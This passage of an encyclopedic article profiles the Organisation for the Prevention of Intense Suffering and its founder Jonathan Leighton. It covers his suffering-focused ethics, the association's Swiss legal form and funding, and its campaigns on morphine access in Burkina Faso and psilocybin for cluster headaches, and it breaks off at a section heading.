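# The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS): its founding, its history and Jonathan Leighton's leadership

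## Jonathan Leighton's background and the ethic he wanted to spread

The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS) is a small Swiss non-profit association that wants society to treat the prevention of intense suffering, in humans and other animals, as its highest ethical priority. Jonathan Leighton, a molecular biologist who became a writer on ethics, founded it in 2016 and still directs it. OPIS defines intense suffering as suffering bad enough to need urgent relief, and extreme suffering as the worst of it, which the sufferer finds literally unbearable.

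Leighton's position is a form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views. People who hold these views put the relief of suffering first, though they may care about other things as well. Knutsson and Vinding, in an introduction to the subject, find the idea in the work of the eighth-century Buddhist philosopher Shantideva.

The best-known modern version is negative utilitarianism. Utilitarians judge an act by its effects on wellbeing, and classical utilitarians treat happiness and suffering as equally important, so they weigh one against the other. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Negative utilitarianism* gives the standard definition of the negative view, that an act is right if and only if it leads to less suffering than any alternative. Suppose one policy would make a million contented people slightly happier and another would spare one person a week of torture.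 A classical utilitarian would have to estimate the benefits of both before choosing, while a negative utilitarian could choose the second immediately because only it reduces suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* names Clark Wolf and Thomas Metzinger among the philosophers who have endorsed negative utilitarianism or something close to it.

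Leighton found much of his audience in effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. Their stock example is cheap malaria prevention. They disagree about what "good" is, so Leighton could argue for his own view within the movement.

### From biochemistry to ethics

Leighton grew up in Montreal, took a degree in biochemical sciences at Harvard in 1988 and earned a doctorate in biochemistry at the University of Basel in 1995. The years come only from the Lifeboat Foundation's biography, *Dr. Jonathan Leighton*. A shorter biography by Olbios gives the same sequence without dates.

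Leighton went into the Swiss fragrance industry, where he worked with perfumers and studied the molecular basis of smell. He was then a marketing manager at Givaudan from 1998 to 2003. From 2005 to 2007 he was a senior consultant at Rochat & Partners, a Geneva communications agency, working mostly on global health and biotechnology. His clients in Geneva included the Gates Foundation. Since October 2007 he has worked independently as a writer, speaker and consultant.

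Leighton explains the change by saying that he had gone into research to improve human welfare but was drawn to bigger questions. Two of them, according to Leighton (2015) in *The Ethics of Impact*, were why there is so much suffering in the world and what matters. His years in communications probably shaped OPIS more than his laboratory work did, since much of what he has produced since then aims to persuade non-specialists. In 2011 and 2012 he also organised and hosted TEDxLausanne, a local conference in the TED format. He did not start the event, which dates from 2010 according to KnowItAll.ch's *Enter our competition to win 2 tickets for TEDxLausanne 2015*.

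### The Battle for Compassion

Leighton's first book, *The Battle for Compassion: Ethics in an Apathetic Universe*, came out in 2011. He wrote it for general readers and explained its reasoning in the 2015 essay. He argued that nothing would matter if no one were there to experience it, so ethics is about the experiences of conscious beings. He called these beings "variations on the same theme", with similar needs in very different circumstances. To be consistent, he reasoned, each of us must give others the consideration we give ourselves, which is the Golden Rule. And if some experiences are so painful that we would do anything to avoid them, society should do its best to ensure that nobody else has them either.

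Leighton concludes from this that torture, war, horrible diseases and extreme poverty have an urgency that economic growth and a museum's art collection lack. He also thinks that, other things being equal, money and time should go where they help the most beings, regardless of which cause the giver feels strongly about. Because many animals can suffer extremely, he considers their treatment in the food industry one of the central moral problems of our time.

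Leighton's argument at that time had a gap. The Golden Rule covers what people want as well as what they dread, so by itself it gives no reason to rank preventing agony above creating joy. That ranking depends on the phrase "do anything to avoid", which is a claim about how strong some experiences are. A classical utilitarian could accept the claim and reply that very great joys are strong too. Leighton addressed this at length only in his second book.

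In 2015 Leighton turned his first book into a 20-minute film, later subtitled in French, Spanish and Arabic. He told Charles Marlow, a Mallorca website, that not everyone has time for a 250-page book, and that he had made the film on his laptop with some animation by a studio in Palma. The audience at a screening in the village of Deià received it warmly, and one viewer wanted it to be compulsory for every current and future leader. Leighton had expected a sympathetic audience there, so their reaction is poor evidence that the film could persuade people who weren't already inclined to agree with him.

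Leighton had more organised allies in the Giordano Bruno Foundation Switzerland (GBS), a think tank for science and ethics that later became the Effective Altruism Foundation. He sat on its advisory council from 2014 to 2016. In March 2015 its website carried the film and the essay, and GBS Schweiz's *The battle for compassion* (2015) summarised the film's message that civilisation needs to get clearer about its core values and should converge on preventing horrible suffering, wherever and in whatever being it occurs. In the essay Leighton praised effective altruism for its practical advice on where to put resources, but he had already begun to doubt some of its thinking. In *New book*, Leighton (2023) dates his reflections to some of his earliest conversations with effective altruists ten years before, when he noticed that many of them used notions like "good" and "value" in their arguments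 without examining them.

That diagnosis leads to Leighton's first answer to what an organisation like OPIS should do, which is to change what people value. In *Promoting compassionate longtermism*, Leighton (2022) wrote that OPIS's long-term goal since its founding had been to promote "compassionate ethics that prioritises the prevention of intense suffering". Such an ethic could reach further than a campaign about one disease because, if enough people held it, it would bear on every cause of suffering, including ones that do not exist yet. In an interview for Sentientism's ethics podcast, *If you combine rationality and compassion you have the essence*, he said, "The real challenge is getting more people to care about suffering".

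OPIS holds that rational argument is usually not enough to make people care, and that spreading compassion also takes empathy and an awareness of what intense suffering is like. Leighton's own history supports this. He discussed the suffering of animals in his 2011 book but, as he told Sentientism, had not yet gone vegan when it appeared. He changed his diet later, after some effective altruists asked him about it and a friend told him about dairy farming. One case proves little, but this one counts against a strategy that relies on books, because Leighton already knew the argument and still needed other people to prompt him to act on it.

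Leighton always wanted to change institutions as well as values. The 2015 essay already calls for new economic and decision-making structures built around preventing intense suffering, as does the film.

### xNU+, letter by letter

*The Tango of Ethics: Intuition, Rationality and the Prevention of Suffering* (2023) is Leighton's fullest statement of the ethic. The tango is between two ways of being in the world, as an intuitive human being who wants to thrive and lead a meaningful life, and as a detached, rational agent who wants to prevent unbearable suffering. Leighton calls his attempt to reconcile them xNU+.

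The U stands for utilitarianism in a narrow sense. Leighton keeps the utilitarian concern with outcomes and with having the largest possible impact, but he does not add happiness and suffering into one total.

The N stands for "negative" and marks the focus on suffering. Leighton bases this focus on a difference in urgency, arguing that suffering, unlike the absence of happiness, in itself calls for change. He asked Sentientism's listeners to imagine a barren, rocky planet in a distant solar system. People may feel an urge to fill it with life, but the planet itself has no need for it.

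The "x" stands for "extreme" or "intense". It limits the priority to severe suffering, which weakens the standard objection that under negative utilitarianism a pinprick could count for more than any amount of happiness. Some versions do have that result. Socrethics, a philosophy website, quotes Toby Ord's definition of a "lexical" form, in which no amount of happiness outweighs any suffering, however small. It also describes a threshold form, in which happiness can compensate only for tolerable suffering. Leighton's view is closest to the threshold form, though he is wary of formal rankings. In *Relieving extreme physical pain in humans* (2018), he suggested that unbearable suffering may differ in kind from a stubbed toe, but stopped short of calling it infinitely more urgent.

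The + is an allowance for human nature. People need to lead happy and meaningful lives and have moral intuitions they will not give up, so an ethic that ignored both would not work in practice.

Part of this dates back to 2011. *‘The Battle for Compassion’*, a post about his first book on the forum LessWrong, reports that Leighton argued for "negative utilitarianism plus", a negative utilitarianism that nevertheless values existence. One commenter objected that a theory with any positive values is no longer negative utilitarianism. The later version answers the objection by placing the desire to thrive and the need to prevent unbearable suffering on distinct ethical levels, so the + is no longer a second quantity added to the same total. The x was mostly a new label, since unbearable experiences were already central to the argument in 2015.

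### Why bliss does not cancel agony

Leighton's example in the 2022 essay is a violent assault that ends in a child's death while the parents watch. On the classical view, one could assign the crime a value of, say, minus ten million and each blissful being a value of plus one. A world with the crime and ten million and one blissful beings would then be better than an empty one. Leighton does not think any number of blissful beings could justify what happened to the child, because their happiness does nothing to lessen the child's need for rescue. In his view, the theorist chooses the exchange rate between suffering and happiness without any objective basis.

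Many philosophers reject this kind of trade because persons are separate, so one person's gain does not compensate for another's loss. Leighton cannot easily use that argument, because he holds that the separateness of persons is an illusion and takes this as a rational ground for caring about a stranger's pain as much as one's own. If the child and the blissful beings are not deeply separate, the case against offsetting has to rest entirely on what extreme suffering is like. He seems content with that, but it leaves readers who do not share his sense of the asymmetry with little other reason to agree.

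Leighton's refusal to add up suffering across people leads him to criticise the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) in *The Tango of Ethics* (2023). Health economists use this measure to count a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as a fraction. Because the fractions add up, he argues, applying the measure to whole populations could rank several people in severe suffering above one healthy person. He admits that this criticism may be more theoretical than based on common usage. He proposes publishing two separate figures alongside a general measure of suffering, so that large numbers of mild complaints could not hide a rare and agonising disease. Years Lived with Severe Suffering would cover levels of about 7 out of 10 and above, and Days Lived with Extreme Suffering would cover levels of about 9 and above.

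Any such cut-off is open to objection. *Against negative utilitarianism*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that some large number of headaches would be as bad as the most extreme torture, and that it would be strange if no amount of happiness could outweigh a headache. If both claims hold, enough happiness outweighs torture. Leighton has to reject the first claim and say that somewhere between the headache and the torture, suffering becomes unbearable and no number of lesser pains can be as bad. This fits reasonably well with how people in agony behave, since some try to end their lives. But pain comes in degrees, and he gives only approximate thresholds.

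### The objection from non-existence

The most familiar objection to views like his is that, if only suffering counts, no universe could be better than one without sentient beings. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, describes the traditional rebuttal of negative utilitarianism as the charge that it morally requires us to end all sentient life. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, calls this the most common argument against the theory. A milder form of the objection is that negative utilitarianism gives no weight to the happiness in happy lives.

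Leighton accepts much of this. In the Sentientism interview, he called it "an entirely valid perspective" that an empty universe would be better than one with enormous suffering, and said that nobody who grasped what extreme suffering meant would design the present world from scratch. But he added that we are already here and have to ask what we can reasonably do, so the view doesn't oblige anyone to take destructive steps.

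The book's reason is that people have strong intuitions in favour of the continuity of life and against knowingly causing harm. Overriding these intuitions causes frustration and a sense of injustice, which are themselves forms of suffering and can lead to conflict and far worse. So anyone who seriously wants less suffering has to respect them. This is a strong reply to someone who would destroy the actual world, since any real attempt would cause terror. It does not answer the case philosophers usually have in mind, in which the end is so sudden and painless that nobody is left to feel frustrated. Leighton's only objection in that case is the +, a human wish to go on existing, which he includes without deriving it from the rest of the theory. Critics will call that ad hoc. He would probably answer that reasoning stops at some point in every ethical theory, and that he is open about where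 it stops in his.

Leighton concedes less about happy lives. A person may value happiness and accept pain for its sake, but he regards that choice as fundamentally different from imposing suffering on someone else. Someone not yet born can't make that choice. He thinks it could be cruel to create a being who is certain to suffer unbearably. In the usual case, a life will probably go well but might include agony. Many people will find it hard to accept his view that, from a detached standpoint, only the risk of agony is ethically urgent, not the likely happiness.

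The + supports human survival only conditionally. Leighton sums up the commitment underlying the tango as the idea that "existence does not justify extreme suffering", and he holds that it is reasonable to try to preserve a future only if it reflects the principle of preventing such suffering. This condition is part of the reason he disagrees with the philosopher William MacAskill about the long-term future.

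## A small Swiss association: legal form, money and people

Leighton founded OPIS in 2016, five years after he began arguing for his ethic in print. He set it up as a non-profit association, a legal form that many Swiss clubs and campaign groups use. OPIS lists Geneva as its official headquarters and CHE406600169 as its Swiss enterprise number. The Swiss authorities have exempted it from tax as a public-benefit organisation.

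The association has its legal seat in Geneva, but its work need not be done there. Leighton writes on the EA Forum, where he posts as jonleighton, that he is officially based in Switzerland but spends much of his time in Greece. His fundraising pages listed his location as Palma in 2020 and Lausanne in 2024. OPIS mentions no office or staff in its description of itself, and he seems to run it from wherever he is.

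### How a Swiss association works

People form a Swiss association by adopting written statutes, which set out its name, purpose, resources and governing bodies within the broad limits of Articles 60 and following of the Swiss Civil Code. The members meet as the general assembly, the association's highest authority, where each normally has one vote. They elect a board, often called a committee, to manage the association's affairs, keep its accounts and represent it. The board can appoint a director for the daily work. Creditors can claim the association's assets for its debts, but normally not the members' own money.

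OPIS publishes its own statutes in English and French. The *Template of statutes of association* from CAGI, Geneva's welcome centre for international staff and NGOs, is therefore only a guide to how such an association usually works. It provides for an assembly at least once a year, a board of three to seven people who serve two-year terms, and a two-thirds vote of all members to dissolve the association. Founders can change most of these details.

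Under Article 74 of the Code, nobody can force a member to accept a change in the association's purpose, so a change needs every member's agreement unless the statutes provide otherwise. CAGI therefore advises founders to describe the purpose broadly. OPIS's purpose of preventing intense suffering is broad enough that it could probably move from work on morphine to government reform without asking its members to accept a new one.

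According to CAGI, board members of a tax-exempt association in Geneva must serve unpaid, apart from expenses and modest attendance fees. Under CAGI's template, paid employees can sit on the board only as advisers. All the association's money must go to its non-profit purpose, and members who leave have no claim on it. If the association closes, whatever remains after it pays its debts must go to another tax-exempt body with similar aims. So Leighton does not own OPIS and could not take its assets with him if he left. Whether he draws a salary as director does not seem to be public. If he does, a rule like the template's would also keep him from voting on the board that supervises him.

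The exemption should also let Swiss taxpayers deduct gifts to OPIS under the same rules as gifts to the Global Detention Project, another Geneva non-profit. That organisation says its donors can claim a federal deduction for gifts of more than 100 francs. In Geneva, they can deduct gifts worth up to 20 percent of their annual net income.

### Where the money comes from

Leighton called OPIS "small" in 2018, and nothing since suggests it has grown much. It does not appear to have published annual accounts, a list of grants or its number of staff. It is probably too small to need a full audit, which becomes compulsory when an association exceeds two of three limits in two successive years: a balance sheet of 10 million francs, a turnover of 20 million francs and 50 full-time employees. Under CAGI's template, the general assembly approves the accounts, so OPIS's members may see figures that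 the public does not. The Global Detention Project offers its audited accounts to anyone who asks, and OPIS could reasonably do the same, since it also asks the public for money.

In 2018, while seeking funds for campaigns on access to morphine, Leighton proposed a hypothetical budget of up to $50,000 for a single country, to pay for advocacy, media outreach and a workshop with health officials. It is the only sum he has put on a project, and he called it somewhat arbitrary.

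By September 2020, Leighton was looking for money to help people with cluster headaches, which are attacks of extreme pain around one eye. In *OPIS initiative on access to psilocybin for cluster headaches*, Leighton (2020) wrote that OPIS had been "relying on mainly small private donations" and had not yet found an institutional EA funder for this kind of project. He was describing one campaign, which doesn't mean that every EA institution had turned OPIS down. Some people in the movement evidently thought the problem worth studying, since 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, had recently added cluster headaches to its list of research questions.

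Leighton has therefore asked the public for money. OPIS had already crowdfunded a 2019 conference in Burkina Faso on palliative care, the care of people with life-threatening illness. In the summer of 2020 he launched a general appeal on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, *Help OPIS Prevent Intense Suffering* (2020), which covered four lines of work. The first was cluster headaches, with lobbying in Finland, a white paper and a guide for patients. The others were morphine for people dying of cancer, a campaign against animal abuse and the "ag-gag" laws that prohibit investigating it, and ethical governance, with a planned white paper and some workshops.

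Four years later, in the *OPIS Autumn 2024 Fundraiser*, Leighton instead put compassionate governance first, meaning public decision-making that aims to meet needs and gives priority to preventing intense suffering. He told donors that OPIS was preparing a guide to the subject for 2025 and conducting a large study of the suffering people experience in different conditions of life. OPIS released the guide in June 2025. The 2020 appeal had already included a white paper or manifesto on the same theme.

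OPIS may be short of money partly because its field receives so little. The Happier Lives Institute (2026), a research group that compares ways of improving people's wellbeing, estimated that the palliative care charities it had found together took in about $6 million a year. Closing the world's morphine shortfall would cost roughly $145 million a year, or about 0.9 percent of the international health aid that went to HIV/AIDS in 2023. The institute's lower estimate of all funding for cluster headaches in rich countries was $2.7 million. In an earlier two-week study of pain, it found little concerted effort to try out solutions, and named OPIS and the pain research grants of Open Philanthropy, a large funder with ties to EA, as notable exceptions.

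OPIS also raises money through the giving site Every.org, under the name "OPIS - Compassionate Governance". Ashgro, a tax-exempt American charity, hosts that project as a fiscal sponsor, which means it receives gifts and grants for projects that have no US charity of their own. Under the standard terms in Ashgro's *FAQs*, the project legally becomes part of Ashgro, which employs the project's leader and typically keeps 5 to 10 percent of the project's revenue, though OPIS's terms may differ. The main attraction of fiscal sponsorship is access to private foundations and donor-advised funds that give only to American public charities.

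OPIS is a slightly odd fit for Ashgro, which looks for projects on AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. OPIS's Every.org page mentions that subject only in a closing clause, about promoting concern for suffering within the field. Ashgro's projects can also do only limited lobbying. OPIS has lobbied for changes in drug law, and might have to keep that work in the Swiss association.

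### A donor who wanted only the human work

OPIS's concern for both humans and animals can deter donors. A reader of Leighton's 2018 post on pain relief suggested that he separate the two kinds of work, at least for potential funders. The reader was very inclined to support better access to opioids for humans, but did not see animal suffering as a priority and did not want to pay for work on it.

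Leighton replied that OPIS was happy to dedicate funds to a specific cause on request. He added that much of its current focus was pain relief anyway, and that even its general ethics advocacy put much of the emphasis on human suffering.

That probably meets the practical worry. Leighton describes OPIS's work against factory farming as a smaller effort, carried out through posts and talks, so there was little animal work for the donor's money to fund. But earmarking a gift for morphine can free other donations for animals, and a donor cannot check how the money is divided without seeing the accounts. Leighton could hardly have gone further and split the organisation in two, because OPIS holds that equal suffering matters equally in any species. It also says that work on animal suffering can often achieve the most with a given amount of resources. A donor who agrees might instead ask why OPIS's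 first projects were for humans.

### People

Leighton, the executive director, seems to be the only person with a continuous public role in OPIS. The association must by law have members and a board, but it names neither in its description of itself. Zoë Gumm and Manu Herrán co-organised the 2020 fundraiser. Leighton was the only organiser on the 2024 GoFundMe page, which may mean that he had less help by then or only that the page didn't need a second organiser.

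Leighton thanked five people for their input to his 2018 paper on pain relief, though this does not make them members or advisers of OPIS. One of them, Lee Sharkey, had written an earlier article that increased OPIS's interest in the subject. Leighton also sits on the advisory board of ClusterFree, a separate initiative for people with cluster headaches.

Leighton does much of the practical work himself. For the video that accompanied OPIS's 2020 policy paper on cluster headaches, he described the storyboard, found an illustrator through people he knew, chose the music and did the editing. Paid specialists might have done it better, but OPIS relied mainly on small donations at the time.

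### Borrowed reach

Few people have heard of OPIS. Ball (2024), an admirer, titled an article about it *The Most Important Org You've Never Heard Of*. Ball praised OPIS as the organisation most singularly aligned with an ethic that focuses on the worst suffering, but this praise is for its principles and isn't evidence of its results.

Partners help OPIS reach people it would not reach alone. It lists 19 organisations with which it has collaborated, but the length of the list is a poor measure of its influence because the ties vary a good deal. OPIS is a member of some networks, an "ally" of another and a signatory of the Plant Based Treaty, which promotes a shift to plant-based food. It also lists the World Health Organisation, without explaining what the two did together.

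Some of the ties have been useful. The International Drug Policy Consortium, a global network that promotes open debate on drug policy, lists OPIS as a member on its website. In November 2020 it carried Leighton's policy paper, *Legalising access to psilocybin to end the agony of cluster headaches* (2020), among its publications. This brought the paper to people who already work on drug law, whom OPIS would have struggled to reach alone.

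The International Association for Hospice & Palliative Care (IAHPC) helped in a similar way with the study Leighton described in his 2024 appeal. In *Survey to Measure Suffering*, the association passed on OPIS's call for 5,000 to 10,000 people who had experienced significant suffering. It also encouraged carers to help relatives who could not answer for themselves. Palliative care workers meet people in severe pain every day, whereas a small organisation finds them hard to recruit through its newsletter.

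OPIS and Hospice Burkina, the palliative care association of Burkina Faso, helped each other. Hospice Burkina had about two dozen volunteers and no regular funding for advocacy when it approached OPIS, which had organised a panel on morphine at the UN Human Rights Council in March 2018. The volunteers knew the country's hospitals and officials. OPIS could offer strategic advice, documents and videos, and Leighton thought the backing of an international organisation would make the local effort more credible. Having organised a UN event gives even a small organisation some credibility with a health ministry.

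### One founder

Nobody outside OPIS seems to have studied how it makes decisions, so the effects of its dependence on Leighton can only be inferred. Some are probably good. The message is unusually consistent because he writes the policy papers and appeals and also wrote *The Tango of Ethics*, the book to which OPIS's ethics page refers readers for its full approach. He can also change direction quickly, as he did in late 2022 when he made governance the stated priority, and he has few colleagues to pay.

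This kind of independence is useful on awkward subjects. A commenter on the 2020 post about psilocybin noted that migraine organisations and a major cluster headache association had tended to avoid discussing controlled substances, probably for fear of losing credibility. OPIS had less reputation to lose, so it could take up the subject early.

OPIS might not survive without Leighton. He was still its executive director ten years after founding it, when he wrote *Governing to prevent the worst suffering* (Leighton, 2026), and no successor is visible. OPIS may also be shorter of his time than of money. It has taken on morphine, cluster headaches, factory farming, health statistics and global governance, and has joined calls for peace between Israelis and Palestinians. A larger staff could divide up these subjects, but at OPIS each new one probably takes Leighton away from the others.

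Leighton's philosophy is a less obvious risk. He asks health ministries to trust him on the care of the dying, and an official who came across his remark about an empty universe might not read the argument behind it. OPIS has no other well-known spokesman.

The legal form offers some protection, because the members can replace the board, the board can look for another director, and the money stays with the association. That protection is weak if the members are few and mostly the founder's friends, and OPIS has not published who they are. The work on pain relief is probably least at risk, because patient groups and palliative care associations have their own reasons to continue it.

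## The case for campaigning on specific causes of pain

Although Leighton wanted to spread an ethic, OPIS's first large projects were about access to morphine, a cheap and very old painkiller. He explained in 2018 that OPIS took up the subject because of the agony of extreme physical pain and how well morphine relieves it. The choice also let OPIS avoid arguing over negative utilitarianism, since someone who rejects that view can still want a woman dying of cancer to have pain relief. Leighton expected classical utilitarians to agree, as well as prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worst off. A morphine campaign can also produce results that are easier to count than a change in values.

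In an early 2017 post on the EA Forum, *Increasing Access to Pain Relief in Developing Countries*, Lee Sharkey examined the subject as a possible cause area, the EA term for a problem that donors might choose to work on. Later that year an expert commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* reported that at least 61.1 million people had experienced serious health-related suffering in 2015. Leighton roughly estimated that 20 to 30 million of them had pain that called for morphine. The commission also found that the world was 48.5 tonnes short of the opioids needed for palliative care. Price was a minor obstacle, since a month's treatment cost about $36 even in poorer countries, which typically pay four times the lowest international price. Leighton put more blame on strict regulations, doctors with no training in pain relief, poor distribution and an exaggerated fear of addiction.

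In March 2018 OPIS held a panel at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva to promote access to morphine as a human right. It also wrote a guide to the issue in several languages for palliative care associations. According to Leighton, this work led Hospice Burkina and the Latin American Association for Palliative Care to ask OPIS for help. By the end of that year he had partners in Burkina Faso and Guatemala and contacts in Mozambique, which gave him a reason to ask whether donors should fund the work.

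### What $40 a patient assumes

Leighton based his 2018 estimate on a small or medium-sized country where 5,000 people a year need morphine and cannot get it. He considered that figure very conservative because it covered only palliative care. He assumed that a campaign would cost $50,000 and have a 5 percent chance of persuading the government to change its policies. A successful campaign would get morphine to half of those in need, or 2,500 patients a year, and he counted the benefit over ten years, for a total of 25,000 patients. Given the 5 percent chance of success, the average campaign would reach 1,250 patients, at $40 each.

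The 5 percent chance is a guess, and the expected number of patients is proportional to it. With a 1 percent chance, the average campaign reaches 250 patients at $200 each. The assumption of ten years is also generous, because Leighton expected some changes to take a few years to put into practice, and a government might eventually have acted without OPIS. If it would have acted after five years, the campaign gets credit for half as many patients, and the cost per patient rises from $40 to $80. The estimate also leaves out the morphine and most of the training, which somebody else would have to pay for.

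Leighton compared this with a malaria programme that saves a life for about $2,000. Since roughly 500 times as many people catch malaria as die of it, he estimated that the programme spares a child the disease for $4. By his figures, the malaria programme helps ten times as many people for the same money and also saves lives. Funding morphine can do as much good only if untreated cancer pain is far worse than a bout of fever, as Leighton believes. Almost anyone can agree that dying patients should have morphine, but the campaign still depends partly on the ethic, because a donor choosing between morphine and bed nets has to decide how much weight to give extreme suffering.

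Leighton also scored the problem on the scales that 80,000 Hours uses to compare causes. He gave it about 10 for scale, 8 or 9 for neglectedness and 4 or 5 for tractability, meaning how much of the problem extra resources would solve. The total came to 23, which he considered comparable to other causes that effective altruists rate highly. But he scored scale and neglectedness for the whole world, and tractability by what doubling resources might do in one country. The total is a reason to look further into the subject, but it is of little use for judging any particular project.

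One reader questioned Leighton's complaint that quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) fail to capture the value of pain relief. The reader noted that the measure allows negative values, so morphine that raised a patient's state from −0.5 to +0.1 would gain 0.6 QALYs per year. That is correct, but a patient with two months to live would still gain only 0.1, and Leighton objected that two months of agony should count for more than that.

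### Side effects and misuse

Another reader doubted that opioids transform patients' lives, based on reviews by the Cochrane Collaboration, which pools the results of medical trials. In one review of long-term treatment for non-cancer pain, 22.9 percent of those taking opioids by mouth stopped because of side effects. In another, 78 percent had some side effect and 7.5 percent had a serious one. Leighton replied that these patients did not have cancer, and that someone who is dying may care much less about side effects than about pain. The evidence on cancer pain, the main complaint of dying patients, mostly supports him. *Pain Cause Exploration 3* (Stewart, Dupret and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Happier Lives Institute, cites a 2017 overview of Cochrane reviews on opioids for cancer pain. According to the overview, about 19 in 20 people with moderate or severe pain who take opioids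 and can tolerate them should have mild pain or none within 14 days.

A third reader raised opioid misuse in West Africa and thought that even a small chance of making it worse could be devastating, especially if the public associated the cause with effective altruism. Leighton answered that the problem there involved codeine and tramadol, which governments control less strictly than morphine. Uganda had distributed morphine as a diluted liquid, which is of little use to people dependent on drugs. Stewart and colleagues report that Uganda's opioid supply rose by 35 percent between 2001 and 2013, while deaths from opioid misuse stayed very low. These are modelled estimates and could miss some deaths, but they show nothing like the American epidemic.

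### Burkina Faso

Martin Lankoandé, an anaesthetist who had trained in palliative care with Anne Merriman at Hospice Africa Uganda, founded Hospice Burkina in 2017. The association wanted a national conference to bring doctors and officials together, but the Ministry of Health refused to pay for one. Lankoandé, Ouédraogo and colleagues (2021) report in *Palliative Care Development in Burkina Faso* that an online appeal with OPIS raised €10,000 towards travel, food, security and a venue. The appeal, OPIS's *Stop the pain in Burkina Faso*, had set the goal of morphine for every patient in severe pain.

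The partners then wrote a document making the case to the ministry, which agreed to support the event. They were also lucky that Lankoandé had previously worked with the new health minister, as Leighton, Lankoandé and Merriman acknowledge in *The Initiative to launch Palliative Care in Burkina Faso*, which the Swiss health network Medicus Mundi published in 2020.

About 100 people met in Ouagadougou on 2 and 3 December 2019. Working groups revised draft strategies on legislation, education and access to medicines, including one on morphine that OPIS had helped to write. The minister, Léonie Claudine Lougué, promised to carry out the recommendations. The day before, some of the organisers had visited two cancer patients at home. One, Mamadou, was in agony and died a week later.

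In his opening talk, Leighton told participants that the final measure of success would be the number of patients spared pain, according to OPIS's *Burkina Faso takes major step forward on palliative care and pain relief*. Neither OPIS nor Hospice Burkina seems to have published that number, so any judgment of success has to rely on indirect evidence.

The early signs were good, although the pandemic caused delays. By August 2021 the National Assembly was considering a law on the right to palliative care, and services were starting in the capital. The ministry had ordered 5 kilograms of morphine powder to make syrup, enough to treat about 1,700 people for a month each at the daily dose Leighton assumed in his cost estimate, if it all reached patients. At least some patients did receive oral morphine. IAHPC (2023) published a photograph, submitted by Lankoandé in 2021, that shows him explaining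 to a widow with advanced breast cancer how to use it at home. But the country still had no national strategy for palliative care and no official in charge of it. Lankoandé and colleagues complained that the ministry's leadership changed so often that they had to keep repeating their advocacy.

Three years later another Burkinabe doctor, Eric Some, had the same trouble with ministers. Ramsey's *It's a Start!* describes Dr Some's training project, which OPIS did not run. The project trained 33 people instead of the planned 15, but public hospitals that had morphine could not or would not share it. Dr Some concluded that the public sector was not ready for palliative care and turned to private clinics.

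The African Palliative Care Association's latest atlas (APCA 2026) gives a somewhat better picture. It counts six specialised palliative care services in Burkina Faso, up from none in the 2017 edition. This conflicts with Ramsey's description of Some's group as the country's only provider, perhaps because the two sources define a provider differently. The increase is also hard to credit to the conference, since the number of services in French-speaking African countries as a whole tripled over the same period. But the atlas does not list Burkina Faso among the countries with a palliative care law or a separate national strategy, or among the few where at least 30 percent of urban primary care centres have oral morphine.

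The campaign probably had some effect, although the government has not done most of what its minister promised. This result is consistent with Leighton's estimate, because a project with a 5 percent chance of success will usually fail, and this one seems to have cost far less than $50,000. But his model counts only complete success. It leaves out partial results such as six small services or a few dozen trained nurses and doctors, which may be what this kind of work usually achieves.

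### Where the later estimates point

The Happier Lives Institute has since become more interested in the subject. *Pain relief* (Dupret, McGuire and Plant, 2023) concluded that opioids for terminal pain were potentially cost-effective and named advocacy for access to them as one of the two most valuable topics for further research. In 2026, Stewart and colleagues judged palliative care more promising than work on either headaches or back and neck pain. Leighton gave feedback on their report, so it is not wholly independent of him.

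Their one worked example is a plan by the charity Pallium India to expand from Kerala into the neighbouring state of Karnataka. The plan would cost $1 million to $2 million and bring palliative care to between 1.1 and 3.1 million people who would otherwise go without. After allowing for the risk of failure, they estimate the benefit at 16 to 108 WELLBYs per $1,000. A WELLBY is a one-point gain in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. They call the estimate highly uncertain and do not yet recommend any charity in the field.

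If both were certain to succeed, the Indian plan would cost roughly $0.30 to $1.80 a person and Leighton's campaign $2 a patient. These costs are similar, so the two calculations differ mainly in the odds of success. Pallium is more likely to succeed because India relaxed its narcotics law in 2014, some two decades after the charity's founder began work in Kerala. The institute's result therefore supports spending on palliative care where the law already permits it. It is much weaker evidence for paying a small foreign organisation to persuade a government, which was OPIS's plan.

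### From morphine to cluster headache

By 2020 OPIS had turned to cluster headache, an obvious choice for an organisation concerned with the worst suffering. The attacks last from 15 minutes to three hours and can come several times a day. About 85 percent of patients have them in bouts of one to three months, and the rest have them for years with little or no break. In a survey that Stewart and colleagues cite, patients rated the pain of an attack at 9.7 out of 10 on average, against 7.2 for labour and 5.4 for migraine.

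Cluster headache is a much smaller problem than the shortage of morphine. OPIS cites a 2025 article by Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues, which used Leighton's proposed measure, Days Lived with Extreme Suffering, and estimated a worldwide total of about 3 million a year for cluster headache. Leighton's lower bound for moderate to severe pain among people who need palliative care in poorer countries was 250 million days a year. The figures are not strictly comparable, because nobody knows how many of those 250 million days involved extreme suffering. But if even one in fifty did, the shortage of morphine causes more extreme suffering than cluster headache does.

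Standard treatments help many patients. Inhaled oxygen can stop an attack, but it takes 10 to 15 minutes and does not work for everyone. Sumatriptan injections work quickly, but their risks to the heart limit their use. Leighton first became interested in the psychedelic drug DMT because some patients reported that it ended attacks within seconds. He then found more evidence for psilocybin, the active substance in "magic mushrooms", as a way of preventing attacks.

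OPIS began its cluster headache initiative with the Finnish Horton Association, a patients' group. *OPIS initiative on access to psilocybin for cluster headaches* describes a plan for a white paper on better treatment, which the partners would present to the Finnish government and then use as an example elsewhere. OPIS still lists the association as a partner but reports no change in Finnish policy.

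The international version came out in November 2020 as the policy paper on legal access to psilocybin. Several neurologists and ethicists co-signed it, including the philosopher Peter Singer. According to Leighton's summary in *Removing the legal barriers to treating the excruciating pain of cluster headaches*, the policy paper recommended that governments let doctors prescribe psilocybin and related substances for the condition, and not prosecute diagnosed patients who possess small amounts for their own treatment. General decriminalisation was a further option.

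### Evidence short of a trial

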